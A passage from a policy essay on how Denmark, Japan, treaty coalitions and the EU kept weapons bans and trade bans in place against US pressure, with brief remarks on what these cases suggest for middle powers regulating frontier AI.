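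Hansen replied five days later with a written statement that he called informal, personal and highly secret, with one copy for each side. According to the State Department's 1968 *Informal Record of Remarks*, he observed that the Americans had submitted no concrete plan and had not asked for Denmark's view, so he had no need to comment. He insisted that nothing about the statement should ever become public. Within weeks, according to a Danish general's later account, he told a NATO meeting that Denmark did not want nuclear weapons on its soil.

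Washington treated his silence as permission. According to Kristensen's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Deployments Disclosed*, the United States kept four nuclear bombs at Thule for most of 1958 and 48 nuclear air-defence weapons from late 1959 to the summer of 1965, and regularly flew nuclear-armed B-52 bombers over Greenland until 1968. The Danes knew that B-52s often flew over, but the Americans did not tell them about the weapons. The National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* quotes a State Department view that the United States could do "almost anything, literally, that we want to in Greenland".

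On 21 January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion. Denmark was less than 48 hours from a general election. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crash quotes the prime minister, Jens Otto Krag, as announcing that "there can be no overflights over Greenland by aircraft carrying nuclear weapons". The plane had been circling above the base to keep watch on an early-warning radar, but officials of both countries said that it had come to Thule because of an emergency.

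The crash brought Denmark closer to a real ban than ten years of declarations had. The day after it, the US Air Force ordered nuclear weapons off its airborne patrols. The new Danish government asked for an absolute ban on nuclear flights and storage in Greenland, and for American support for a public announcement, but Washington agreed to neither. Leddy's *Briefing Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs* describes the secret settlement of May 1968, which still let the United States fly nuclear weapons over Greenland or store them there if both governments agreed this was necessary. The United States also warned the Danes that in a sudden emergency it might make such flights without consulting them.

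On 31 May the Danish foreign ministry told the public, without mentioning either exception, that nuclear arms "may not be stocked in Greenland" and that planes carrying them could not fly over it. A second State Department *Editorial Note* records that the Danish ambassador had assured the Americans beforehand that the wording took account of US interests. So Denmark had gained a say over nuclear weapons in Greenland, which it had not had in practice since 1957, but it told its citizens that the weapons were banned.

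That account lasted until American records released in 1993 showed that the flights had been routine. Former workers at Thule, who feared that the contamination had made them ill, also pressed for answers. In the summer of 1995 the foreign minister, Niels Helveg Petersen, assured reporters that no nuclear weapons had ever been on the ground in Greenland. Days later the US government informed him by letter that some had. It warned that it would neither confirm nor deny the letter's contents if they became public, as Kristensen recounts in *U.S. Letter to the Danish Government Confirms Nuclear Weapons in Greenland*. The Danish government disclosed them anyway and commissioned a historical inquiry.

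The inquiry concluded in 1997 that Danish governments in the 1960s had publicly banned nuclear weapons while secretly accepting them. Its mandate covered events only through the 1968 crash, so it never examined what allied warships had brought into Danish ports.

### Japan's third principle

In Japan the arrangement depended on what counted as an "introduction" of nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato declared in 1967 that Japan would not make nuclear weapons, possess them or let anyone bring them in. The Japan Times' *Come clean on secret agreement* (2009) gives the usual reading of the third principle, which rules out weapons in transit as well as weapons stationed in Japan. The United States had separately agreed to consult Japan before any introduction. If a port call by a nuclear-armed ship was not an introduction, the United States did not have to consult Japan about it, and as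 long as it did not ask, Tokyo could maintain that no weapons had come in.

Japanese governments denied for decades that any understanding existed, even as American documents contradicted them. The denials became untenable in 2009. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed almost without a break, was about to lose an election, and several retired diplomats chose then to talk, as Tanaka and Wampler describe in *Nuclear Noh Drama*. One was Ryohei Murata, the foreign ministry's top civil servant from 1987 to 1989. He said that when the two countries revised their security treaty in 1960, seven years before Japan adopted the principle, they agreed that Japan would tacitly approve stopovers by nuclear-armed ships and aircraft.

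The new government, led by Yukio Hatoyama's Democratic Party, appointed a panel of experts, which in March 2010 confirmed "a tacit agreement" that had let nuclear-armed American ships into Japanese ports, according to Kyodo News' *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov't policy shift* (2010). The panel's finding was weaker than Murata's account. Japan Press Weekly, a publication of the Japanese Communist Party, objected in *Government reports on Japan-U.S secret pacts* (2010) that the panel had found no explicit agreement on port calls, although the foreign minister and the American ambassador had signed a secret "Record of Discussion" on nuclear weapons in 1960.

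The panel found that many key documents were missing, so the exact terms may never be clear. Kazuhiko Togo, a former head of the ministry's treaties bureau, testified that he had left his successor 58 relevant documents in five red file boxes, according to The Japan Times' *Holes in diplomatic history* (2010).

The disclosure did little damage to the alliance. American surface ships had stopped carrying nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, so admitting the old visits did not interfere with any new ones. Washington had asked Tokyo not to let the inquiry harm relations, and *Politics of Well-Known Japanese "Secrets" Risk American Nuclear Umbrella* (Klingner, 2010), written for the Heritage Foundation, treated the affair as a danger to American protection. Hatoyama said there was no need to change the three principles.

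The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun drew the opposite conclusion. In an editorial quoted in IDSA's *Japan unveils existence of a secret nuke pact with the US*, it proposed exempting port calls and transit from the third principle, so that American deterrence could work for Japan without another secret agreement. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to promise parliament that her planned revision of the national security strategy would keep the principles. She had earlier questioned whether Japan could rely on American nuclear weapons while refusing to let them in.

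### Who had to know, and who checked

The three countries' bans sounded much alike. They differed in what the host government had to establish about a particular ship.

| Rule | What the host had to know or say | Who decided whether a ship complied | Effect on American visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1987 Act | Whether the ship carried nuclear weapons | The prime minister, on officials' advice | None by a warship until 2016 |
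| Denmark, before April 1988 | Nothing | Nobody; officials assumed that it did | Visits continued |
| Denmark, April 1988 resolution | It had to remind each ship of the ban | In effect, the captain | Allies warned that visits would stop |
| Denmark, June 1988 formula | It sent embassies a note that left out nuclear weapons | Nobody | Visits continued |
| Japan, third principle | Nothing, unless Washington asked for consultation | In effect, Washington | Visits continued |

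Many accounts from 1988 describe New Zealand as demanding a guarantee from each ship, but the 1987 Act did not require one.

The table supports the idea that a patron can tolerate an unverified ban because the ban hardly binds it. The Danish resolution complicates this, because it caused trouble even though it included no checks. According to Hansard, a British minister said in May 1988 that Denmark's policy was well known to its allies. The trouble came from applying the ban to particular ships, which would have made each captain either imply whether the ship carried nuclear weapons or openly break the ban. Washington could tolerate a general statement of Danish policy, even one it disliked, as long as nobody applied it to a ship.

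AI rules can divide in the same way. A government that asks developers to follow safety principles but never examines a model gives Washington little to object to, but it also learns little about the model. Most middle powers do not legally require evaluations, so their rules are still closer to Denmark's ban than to New Zealand's. The Danish case suggests that objections may start before any testing, once a regulator has to make a finding about a named company's model.

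### What the bans were worth at home

A ban that barely constrains an ally may still be useful to the government that declares it. The bans helped Danish and Japanese leaders reconcile voters who disliked nuclear weapons with an alliance that depended on them. Denmark's ban also had some substance, since the revelations concerned Greenland and visiting ships, and no evidence has emerged that the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Denmark proper. According to CSIS's *Nordic Nukes*, Denmark and Norway also kept their bans partly to avoid provoking Moscow.

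But the bans' value at home depended on people believing they were enforced, and the governments protected that belief with false statements. Danish voters could not judge the risk of an accident in Greenland because ministers denied that the flights took place. Japanese members of parliament asked about port calls for decades and got denials. By the time the truth came out, most of the officials who had made the decisions were retired or dead, and it was too late to vote on the policy.

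Denmark's open dissent drew almost no American reprisals, but it later became an argument at home for staying close to Washington. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, prime minister from 2001, repeatedly cited the footnotes of the 1980s as an example of disloyalty to Denmark's main ally, and he was determined that it should never happen again. His government joined the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The ban itself has lasted. On 3 December 2026 Denmark and France agreed to cooperate on nuclear deterrence. Their joint statement, published by the Danish prime minister's office (Statsministeriet) as *Fælleserklæring om dansk-fransk samarbejde om nuklear afskrækkelse*, places the cooperation within existing Danish nuclear policy. Peter Viggo Jakobsen of the Royal Danish Defence College told Erfurth (2026), in *Danmark underskriver atomaftale*, that nuclear weapons on Danish soil were not in prospect but could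 be the end point of a very long process. Public opinion may be moving faster. In June, Vibjerg (2026) reported in *Det er »meget opsigtsvækkende«* that many Danes would now accept nuclear weapons on Danish soil even in peacetime.

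## Two weapons treaties written without the United States: landmines and nuclear arms

New Zealand acted alone when it banned nuclear-armed ships, which let Washington make an example of it. Allies can also write a ban with dozens of other countries, even if the United States stays out. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, and a different group of states did it with nuclear weapons in 2017. Both groups negotiated where no major military power could block the text, worked closely with campaigners, and went ahead when the United States would not join.

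By 2013 every NATO member except the United States had joined the landmine treaty, as had Japan and Australia. No NATO member has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and neither have Japan, Australia or South Korea.

### Canada's invitation

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, and it can stay live for years after a war. In 1996 international law only limited how armies used such mines. Countries would normally have negotiated a ban at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, but the Conference decides by consensus, so any large producer could have blocked it.

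Canada therefore called its own conference, in Ottawa in October 1996. Fifty countries, including the United States, pledged to work for a ban, but Washington would not accept a deadline. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by inviting everyone back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet written. State Department and Pentagon officials resented both the surprise and the date, according to the Wilson Center's *Global Land Mine Elimination and the Ottawa Convention*, a summary of a talk by the Canada specialist Christopher Kirkey.

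The United States first took full part in the talks in September 1997, at the last round in Oslo, and asked for several changes. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* describes two that mattered most. The United States wanted to keep using mines in Korea and to loosen the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The draft allowed an anti-tank mine to have an anti-tampering device if the device was attached to or under the mine. Adding "or near" would have let the United States keep three anti-tank systems that included anti-personnel mines.

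When the others refused the Korean exception, the Americans asked instead to put off parts of the treaty for nine years. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that Australia, Germany and Spain would have supported some of these demands, but that the United States withdrew rather than force a vote it expected to lose. On 17 September President Clinton announced that he would not sign. Garamone (1997) reported for the US military's news service that Clinton said he would not send soldiers abroad without making them as secure as possible, and called the mines on the border between the two Koreas a key part of the defence there. Axworthy said the other governments "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

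In December, 122 states signed the landmine treaty. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, a record kept by the Dutch government, shows that Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Australia all signed on the first day. Greece signed but said it would ratify only when conditions allowed, and it did so in 2003. Turkey joined that same year. South Korea has never joined.

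### Clauses that keep allied cooperation possible

Members of the landmine treaty promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and never to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. The second promise was awkward for American allies, whose officers plan and fight alongside American troops. A Canadian on a joint staff might break the treaty if the Americans in the same operation laid mines.

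The treaty does not allow reservations, which exempt a state from part of a text. Several allies instead attached declarations explaining how they understood the word "assist". Canada declared that merely taking part in a joint operation with a non-member's forces was not assistance, even if those forces used mines. Britain, the Czech Republic and Poland declared much the same. Australia went furthest, limiting "assist" to direct physical participation. On that reading, Australian soldiers may guard Americans who are laying mines and benefit from mines that others have laid.

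Canada repeated the distinction in its own law. The *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* (1997) lets Canadians join military operations with the forces of a country outside the treaty if they do not give "active assistance" in using mines. In August 1998 the chief of the defence staff told senior officials that Canadian personnel in joint operations must not help use mines or plan their use, according to a Canadian report held by the United Nations. A Canadian officer could therefore help plan a joint attack, but not the use of mines in it.

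The allies faced the same problem ten years later with cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to go off and later kill civilians. Norway and other states ran a second independent negotiation in 2007 and 2008. The United States did not attend even as an observer, but it lobbied hard. A Pentagon official warned that the draft's ban on assistance could affect American operations with NATO allies (Noel 2008, *Proposed Treaty Threatens Operations with NATO Allies*). Three months later, while delegates were meeting in Dublin, a State Department official said the draft could make military cooperation a crime (Arms Control Association, *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty*). According to Disarmament Diplomacy, the Americans also raised the question of their bases in allied countries, and joint operations were among the last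 points negotiators settled.

This time negotiators wrote the solution into the treaty. Article 21 allows members to cooperate militarily with non-members that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". Members still may not use, make, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of weapon is entirely their own. In return, they must urge non-members to join and must make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using the weapons. *Interoperability and National Legislation*, a 2012 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, says a few states could not have supported the treaty without this article.

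The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2011) records that campaigners called the article politically motivated and vague. Governments have interpreted it very differently. New Zealand's law protects soldiers who merely take part in joint operations. The ICRC objected that other countries had passed or were considering laws letting their forces transport cluster munitions for an ally, or letting an ally store them on their territory. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2010) reported that American cables leaked in 2010 concerned US cluster munitions on Diego Garcia, a British territory in the Indian Ocean. Britain had ratified the treaty in May of that year.

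In 2015 Australia, Britain, Canada and Lithuania went further and objected when members condemned the use of cluster munitions "by any actor", arguing that this was incompatible with Article 21. Human Rights Watch (2021) rejects that argument, and the text gives it little support, since the same article obliges members to discourage use. But Article 21 has done what its supporters wanted. In a 2025 House of Lords debate, reprinted in Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention*, the government said that British forces had fought alongside all their allies since the treaty took effect in 2010, whether or not those allies were members.

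### What the treaties cost, and what they changed

Canada, which had led the landmine treaty process, suffered the most diplomatic damage from it. Kirkey said that the State Department felt Canada had undermined trust between the two countries, and that Canada had not considered this when it set the deadline. The United States did not suspend its guarantee to any ally for joining either treaty. Suspending it for so many allies, as it had for New Zealand, would have been hard, and the declarations and Article 21 had removed much of the military reason to do so.

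Joining also meant giving up weapons. Members of the landmine treaty had four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear the mines on their territory, though they could ask for more time for clearance. Canada destroyed 92,551 mines, a small sacrifice for a country that expected no invasion. The sacrifice was larger for Finland, which joined only in 2012.

The landmine treaty has influenced American practice without binding it. The United States has spent heavily on clearing mines, and in 2014 President Obama brought its policy closer to the treaty's terms everywhere except Korea. He promised to look for ways to join but set no date (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2016). The Trump administration dropped those limits in 2020. The Biden administration restored them in 2022 but sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine two years later. The treaty on cluster munitions has had even less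 effect. In July 2023 the United States announced it would give Ukraine its stocks of artillery-fired cluster munitions, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*.

### The nuclear ban treaty

On 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did all their allies except the Netherlands, which cast the only vote against. According to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, one reason the Dutch gave was that the treaty was incompatible with their NATO membership.

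The treaty bans developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Like the landmine treaty, it also bans helping others do any of this, so it rules out relying on a nuclear umbrella.

Washington tried to stop the treaty from taking effect, which required fifty ratifications. In October 2020, when the total was close to fifty, it wrote to governments that had ratified and asked them to withdraw. Beatrice Fihn, who led the main campaign for the treaty, said several diplomats had confirmed receiving the letters (*U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). The fiftieth ratification came within days, and the treaty took effect in January 2021. Most of the countries that had ratified had no American nuclear protection to lose. The Philippines and Thailand, which have defence ties with Washington, have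 also joined, but neither takes part in American nuclear planning.

The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The treaty's members adopted a declaration rejecting "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and called on every other state to join (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

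### Sweden's decision

Sweden shows most clearly how American pressure worked, because it wanted a ban and had no formal American security guarantee. It was not yet in NATO, though it trained and planned with the alliance. It took part in the negotiations, proposed about twenty amendments and voted for the final text, though it said parts of the text fell short of what it wanted. The foreign minister, Margot Wallström, had said that Sweden intended to sign.

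At the end of August 2017, Swedish newspapers reported that the US defence secretary, James Mattis, had written to his Swedish counterpart, Peter Hultqvist, warning Sweden not to sign the nuclear weapons ban treaty (The Local's *US Defence Secretary Mattis warned Sweden not to sign anti-nuclear weapons treaty* (2017)). Defense News' *Mattis reportedly threatens Swedish defense cooperation over nuclear treaty* (2017) gives the fullest account in English. According to the Swedish reporting it drew on, Mattis wrote that signing could harm cooperation between the two countries' defence industries and would rule out joining NATO later. Sweden's privileged status as a NATO partner was also due for renewal that October. The Pentagon declined to discuss the letter but said it "strongly discourages" states from joining the treaty.

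Jim Townsend, a former Pentagon official responsible for Europe and NATO, doubted that the threat was credible. He said that his office had also urged allies not to sign, but that downgrading relations with a close friend "in a dangerous neighborhood" would hurt the United States too. The same reluctance follows from Drezner's argument. But Townsend agreed with Mattis that Sweden could not join NATO and keep to the ban.

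Kay Bailey Hutchison, the US ambassador to NATO, then warned that signing would cause problems in Sweden's relations with the alliance. Wallström replied on television in January 2018, "We do not care about threats" (Daily Sabah, *Sweden defies US NATO threats over UN nuclear ban treaty*, 2018). But her government was split. Hultqvist reportedly opposed signing, and the prime minister, Stefan Löfven, said little, according to *Sweden's Choice*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank.

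By then the government had passed the question to an official inquiry. Its terms covered disarmament, defence cooperation, Swedish law and the possibility of withdrawing (Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2017). Ambassador Lars-Erik Lundin conducted the inquiry, discussed the issues with more than a hundred people and reported in January 2019.

In Lundin (2019), *Utredning av konsekvenserna av ett svenskt tillträde till konventionen*, he concluded that Sweden should neither sign nor join the treaty in its existing form. Part of his case concerned disarmament. Members do not have to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, or accept its stricter inspections, which Sweden had long promoted. The rest concerned security:

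- The treaty does not define forbidden assistance. Much of the knowledge and equipment behind nuclear weapons also has civilian uses, so companies and foreign armed forces could not be sure what Swedish law would allow. Joint exercises and staff postings might stall.
- Because the treaty condemns nuclear umbrellas, joining would amount to criticising the strategy of almost all Sweden's neighbours and partners in NATO. Lundin expected them to hesitate to keep working with Sweden as closely as before. They would still plan for a war in the region, but with less regard for Swedish interests.
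- Sweden would "without any doubt" shut itself out of NATO for as long as NATO relied on nuclear weapons.

Supporters had suggested that Sweden join the treaty and then improve it from inside. Lundin answered that Sweden would have to promise to promote a text while trying to change it, and that he had found no sign that the other members would accept most of the amendments they had already refused. He also considered the clauses that had helped allies join the landmine and cluster treaties, but thought comparisons with those treaties were "not really applicable".

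His forecasts about defence cooperation are hard to verify. They rested on public statements by the United States, Britain and France and on interviews with allied officials, who had good reason to sound firm. Wallström believed that Sweden could sign and keep its defence partnerships. Harvard's human rights clinic also argued for joining in its *Submission to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs* (2019), which cited polls showing strong public support.

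On 12 July 2019 Wallström announced that Sweden would not sign the nuclear ban treaty but would seek to attend meetings as an observer. "You also have to be a realist," she told reporters (The Local's *Sweden declines to sign UN nuclear ban treaty* (2019)). She said that the treaty had no clear definition of a nuclear weapon and that there was no majority for it in parliament (Associated Press 2019).

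American pressure was probably one cause of this decision but not the only one. Sweden had formally stated its doubts about the text seven weeks before the Mattis letter became public, and Wallström gave other reasons for not signing. But the warnings gave Lundin evidence for his claim that joining would have harmful consequences, and they helped the ministers who already opposed it. Austria and Ireland, two other EU members outside NATO, joined the treaty, but both are farther from Russia than Sweden and worked less closely with American forces.

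The decision later mattered more than the government had planned. Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, and its then prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he was open to hosting nuclear weapons in Sweden in wartime (Zawya's *Swedish PM says open to hosting nuclear weapons in wartime*).

### Why the allies joined one treaty and not the other

Allies in Europe could give up landmines without weakening the American promise to defend them, whereas NATO's strategy depends on nuclear weapons. Korea is an exception that supports this explanation, because American commanders there treated mines as part of an ally's defence, and neither the United States nor South Korea joined the landmine treaty.

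Whether the weapon could be replaced also mattered. By asking for nine years to phase out its mines, the United States implied that it could eventually manage without them. Nobody offered the allies a replacement for the nuclear umbrella. Lundin objected that the treaty would remove their protection while the threat remained.

The treaties also differed on joint operations. Under the landmine treaty, governments could separate what their own soldiers did with mines from what the Americans did, and write this into a declaration or a clause. A similar clause in the nuclear treaty might have protected a Swedish officer on a NATO staff, but it could not have helped a country like the Netherlands, because the treaty forbids relying on an ally's nuclear threat.

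Each of these differences could help explain why allies joined the landmine treaty but not the nuclear one, so the two treaties alone cannot show which mattered most. The cluster munitions talks suggest that joint operations mattered a great deal, since some allies insisted on Article 21, which lets members conduct military operations with states outside the treaty. Timing may also have played a part, because European governments felt safe in 1997, but by 2017 Russia had annexed Crimea.

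This suggests that a safety rule for frontier AI models sold to the public would strain an alliance less than one that covered models used in joint military work. A government could explicitly exempt those military uses, as Article 21 did, though it might then have to resist pressure to interpret the exemption more broadly.

### The border states leave the landmine treaty

In 2025 five NATO members on Russia's border gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the last one, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026.

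That March, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had attributed the decision to the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Their countries might have to stop an invasion by land, and mines are cheap and hard to replace for that. There is no sign that Washington asked them to leave. They also did not need to leave to fight beside American troops, which Poland's declaration already allowed. Norway, which has a short Arctic border with Russia, has stayed in the treaty.

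Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. Instead, in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the treaty does not provide for.

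## Hormone-treated beef and genetically modified crops

The European Union has banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones since 1989, over American objections. In 1999 arbitrators at the World Trade Organization (WTO) calculated that the ban cost American exporters $116.8 million a year. The disputes over ships and weapons treaties never produced such a figure. The United States was then free to impose punitive tariffs on that amount of European trade, but the EU kept the ban. A second dispute, over genetically modified crops, ended without retaliation.

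### The ban and the first tariffs

American ranchers have used growth hormones since the 1950s because treated cattle put on weight faster on less feed. The dispute concerns six hormones, of which three (estradiol, progesterone and testosterone) occur naturally in cattle and three are synthetic.

In *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, a history written for the US Congress, Johnson (2014) traces the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef to the 1970s. French veal producers had illegally used a synthetic hormone, DES, and consumers linked it to reports of hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. The EU began restricting hormones in 1981 and applied the full ban, to its own farmers and to imports, on 1 January 1989. It acted under what it calls the precautionary principle, which supports protective action before the science is complete.

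The same day, the United States imposed 100 percent tariffs on European food worth about $93 million a year. No international panel had authorised them. The tariffs lasted until May 1996, and the EU did not change its rule.

### What the EU had to prove

The WTO began in 1995, along with its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, the SPS Agreement. The agreement lets a country choose how much risk to accept and set stricter rules than international food standards, but the country must base its rules on a risk assessment. The United States and Canada brought WTO cases against the ban in 1996.

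In August 1997 a WTO panel found that the EU had breached trade rules in three ways: it had departed from international standards, had no adequate risk assessment, and had made arbitrary distinctions that amounted to a disguised restriction on trade. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body overturned two of these findings, and the European Commission welcomed this as a victory for consumers, according to CORDIS's *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones*. But the Appellate Body upheld the finding on risk assessment, which was enough for the EU to lose the case.

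The WTO judges' report in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) is the main authority on how much evidence a cautious government needs. A risk assessment does not have to put a number on the danger. A government may rely in good faith on a minority view among qualified scientists, and it may consider how farmers might misuse a drug. But the evidence must address the particular risk. The EU had relied on general research linking hormones to cancer, not on studies of the residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert had estimated a small added risk of breast cancer, but he had not studied the residues himself, and the judges did not think his opinion was enough. They also held that a government must assess the risk even if it invokes the precautionary principle.

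The EU had until 13 May 1999 to comply. It commissioned 17 studies but had not finished its review by then, and it left the ban in place.

### How the arbitrators calculated the price

The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of European trade a year. It had first claimed about $900 million in damage, according to Raghavan's *US beef-hormone damage set at $117 million*. The EU put the loss at no more than $53 million. The three arbitrators accepted neither side's figure and made their own estimate, set out in the WTO's *European Communities* (1999).

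They estimated how much beef American producers would have sold to Europe each year if the EU had lifted the ban by the deadline, then subtracted the hormone-free beef that the producers could sell there despite the ban.

| Step | High-quality beef | Offal, such as liver and tongue |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales without the ban | 11,500 tonnes × 92% × $5,342 = $56.5 million | 65,568 tonnes × 81.6% × $1,689 = $90.4 million |
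| Less hormone-free sales | $31.8 million × 75% = $23.9 million | $2.5 million × 75% = $1.8 million |
| Deduction for pet food | None | 5% |
| Trade lost | $32.7 million | $84.1 million |

An EU import quota capped beef sales at 11,500 tonnes, shared between American and Canadian exporters, and the arbitrators assigned the Americans 92 percent. Offal had no quota, so the arbitrators started from average exports in 1986 to 1988 and lowered that figure because Europeans were eating less offal. They counted only 75 percent of existing hormone-free sales because EU inspectors had begun testing every American shipment. They also deducted pet food because the ban covered only meat for people.

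The arbitrators excluded $20.1 million for sales that American marketing campaigns might have won, because they considered those sales too speculative. They also refused to add anything as punishment. Retaliation was meant to induce the EU to comply, they wrote, but it could not exceed the trade that the ban had prevented. Canada was allowed to retaliate against C$11.3 million of trade, then about US$7.7 million. That was a fifth of what it had asked for, according to CNNfn's *WTO clears U.S. sanctions* (1999).

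The $116.8 million award allowed the United States to put prohibitive tariffs on goods that had been earning European exporters that much a year; the EU did not have to pay the sum itself. The United States imported nearly $200 billion of goods from the EU in 1999, so the tariffs covered about 0.06 percent of that trade. They remained until May 2011. Even if they and the earlier tariffs had stopped every sale they applied to, European exporters would have lost roughly $2 billion in sales over both periods, about 1 percent of what they sold to the United States in 1999.

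These costs were much lower than the severe ones that Bapat and colleagues linked to successful sanctions. WTO law kept them small by requiring retaliation to match the damage. This tends to produce a fairly even deadlock, from which Drezner expected few concessions. In *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, Spamann disputes that the matching works and argues that it is a mistake to think of WTO retaliation as restoring a balance between the two sides.

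### The goods Washington chose

The United States chose which goods to target, up to the amount set by the arbitrators, from a list worth $918 million a year. It could have used the whole allowance on fresh and frozen pork, which came to $119.7 million, but it spread the tariffs across many products, including goose pâté, truffles, Dijon mustard, French chocolate and Roquefort cheese.

American officials said their sanctions targeted France, Germany, Italy and Denmark, the countries with the most influence in keeping the ban, according to Farmers Weekly's *WTO approves US beef sanctions* (1999). They spared Britain, which wanted the ban lifted. Americans bought only about $4.3 million of Roquefort a year, a sum that was trivial for France but mattered to the cheesemakers. The sanctions concentrated the losses in order to make a small total politically painful.

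The United States had told the arbitrators that it did not intend to rotate the goods on the list. In 2000 Congress passed a law requiring the government to do so periodically, to keep more exporters worried. The government first used this power in January 2009, when it announced a new list that added products from countries that had recently joined the EU and raised the tariff on Roquefort to 300 percent. It then postponed the change to allow for talks.

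The tariffs also hurt Americans, and critics pointed out that they did nothing directly for American ranchers. Gilda Industries, which imported toasted bread from Spain, sued the US government over them, and according to Johnson the court ordered a refund.

### A ban that stayed, and a quota

In 2003 the EU rewrote the ban. Its scientists had concluded that estradiol causes cancer, so it banned that hormone permanently. It banned the other five provisionally, saying too little was known to estimate their risk. The SPS Agreement allows provisional measures where the evidence is insufficient, provided the government seeks more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The EU argued that it now complied and that the tariffs should end.

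The United States replied that the studies contained nothing new and were not a risk assessment. It cited reviews by a joint expert committee of two UN agencies, by British and Australian regulators, and by a conference the EU had held in 1995. These reviews found no evidence of a health risk from natural hormones used to promote growth. In 2007, the EU's food safety agency reviewed newer research and found convincing evidence of an association between eating red meat and some hormone-dependent cancers, but said it was "currently unknown" whether hormone residues contributed.

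In October 2008 the Appellate Body left both the ban and the tariffs in place. It overturned a panel's finding against the rewritten ban but did not decide whether the ban was lawful, and recommended a further proceeding to settle this. The EU welcomed the reversal but regretted that the tariffs could continue, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* (2008).

The WTO cannot force a government to repeal a law, so a government that can bear the authorised tariffs can keep a banned measure for as long as it likes. Legally, though, the EU still had to comply, because the arbitrators treated retaliation as a temporary last resort until it did.

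The two sides settled in May 2009 without agreeing about the science. The EU opened a duty-free quota of 20,000 tonnes for high-quality beef from cattle raised without hormones, in addition to the old 11,500 tonnes, and raised the new quota to 48,200 tonnes in 2012. The United States dropped its planned new tariff list and ended the remaining tariffs in 2011. Its exporters shipped about 16,500 tonnes under the quota in 2010, roughly three times as much as in 2008. Some American farm groups were unhappy that the ban remained.

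Other countries could also use the new quota, and they took a growing share of it. In 2019 the EU agreed to reserve part of the quota for the United States, rising to 35,000 tonnes over seven years. The EU thus ended the losses to its cheese and pâté makers by giving a benefit to American ranchers who followed its rule. A middle power with a disputed AI rule could similarly reward developers that comply, for example with quicker approval or public contracts.

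### Protection or precaution

American ranchers have long argued that the ban was a trade barrier disguised as a health rule, and some evidence supports this. In the 1980s the EU paid to store large beef surpluses, and European cattle farmers worried about cheaper American imports. Because the industry was already producing too much beef, it gave up little when the EU banned a drug that makes cattle grow faster.

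The EU replied that the ban applied equally to European farmers, that consumers wanted it, and that each WTO member may choose its own level of protection. The Appellate Body had also overturned the panel's finding that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. Consumer distrust was real, and it grew in the 1990s after scientists linked mad cow disease, which has nothing to do with hormones, to a fatal human illness. The ban was probably meant both to protect European farmers from competition and to satisfy consumers. The WTO did not have to separate these motives, because the EU lost in 1998 for lack of a proper risk assessment.

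A middle power with no frontier developer could more easily defend an AI rule against a charge of protectionism, because it would have no domestic industry to protect. But it could not show that its own companies bore the same costs. The SPS Agreement does not cover software, so it would not require the same kind of proof for an AI rule. Washington could still object that nobody had shown a restricted model to be dangerous, and a government could answer much better if it had tested the model itself.

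### The halt on genetically modified crops

In October 1998 the EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops, although no law required it to. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe this as a political decision by member states to halt approvals until they had agreed on and put in place a more rigorous system. Some governments also banned crops that the EU had already approved.

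In May 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina began a WTO case over Europe's halt to approvals of genetically modified crops. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the panel that the halt had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict trade in these crops. The United States had similarly worried that other countries would follow New Zealand's nuclear ban.

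The EU denied that it had halted approvals. In September 2006 the panel found that the EU had done so from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was set up (WTO, 2006). The panel also ruled that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether genetically modified crops were safe. The EU did not appeal.

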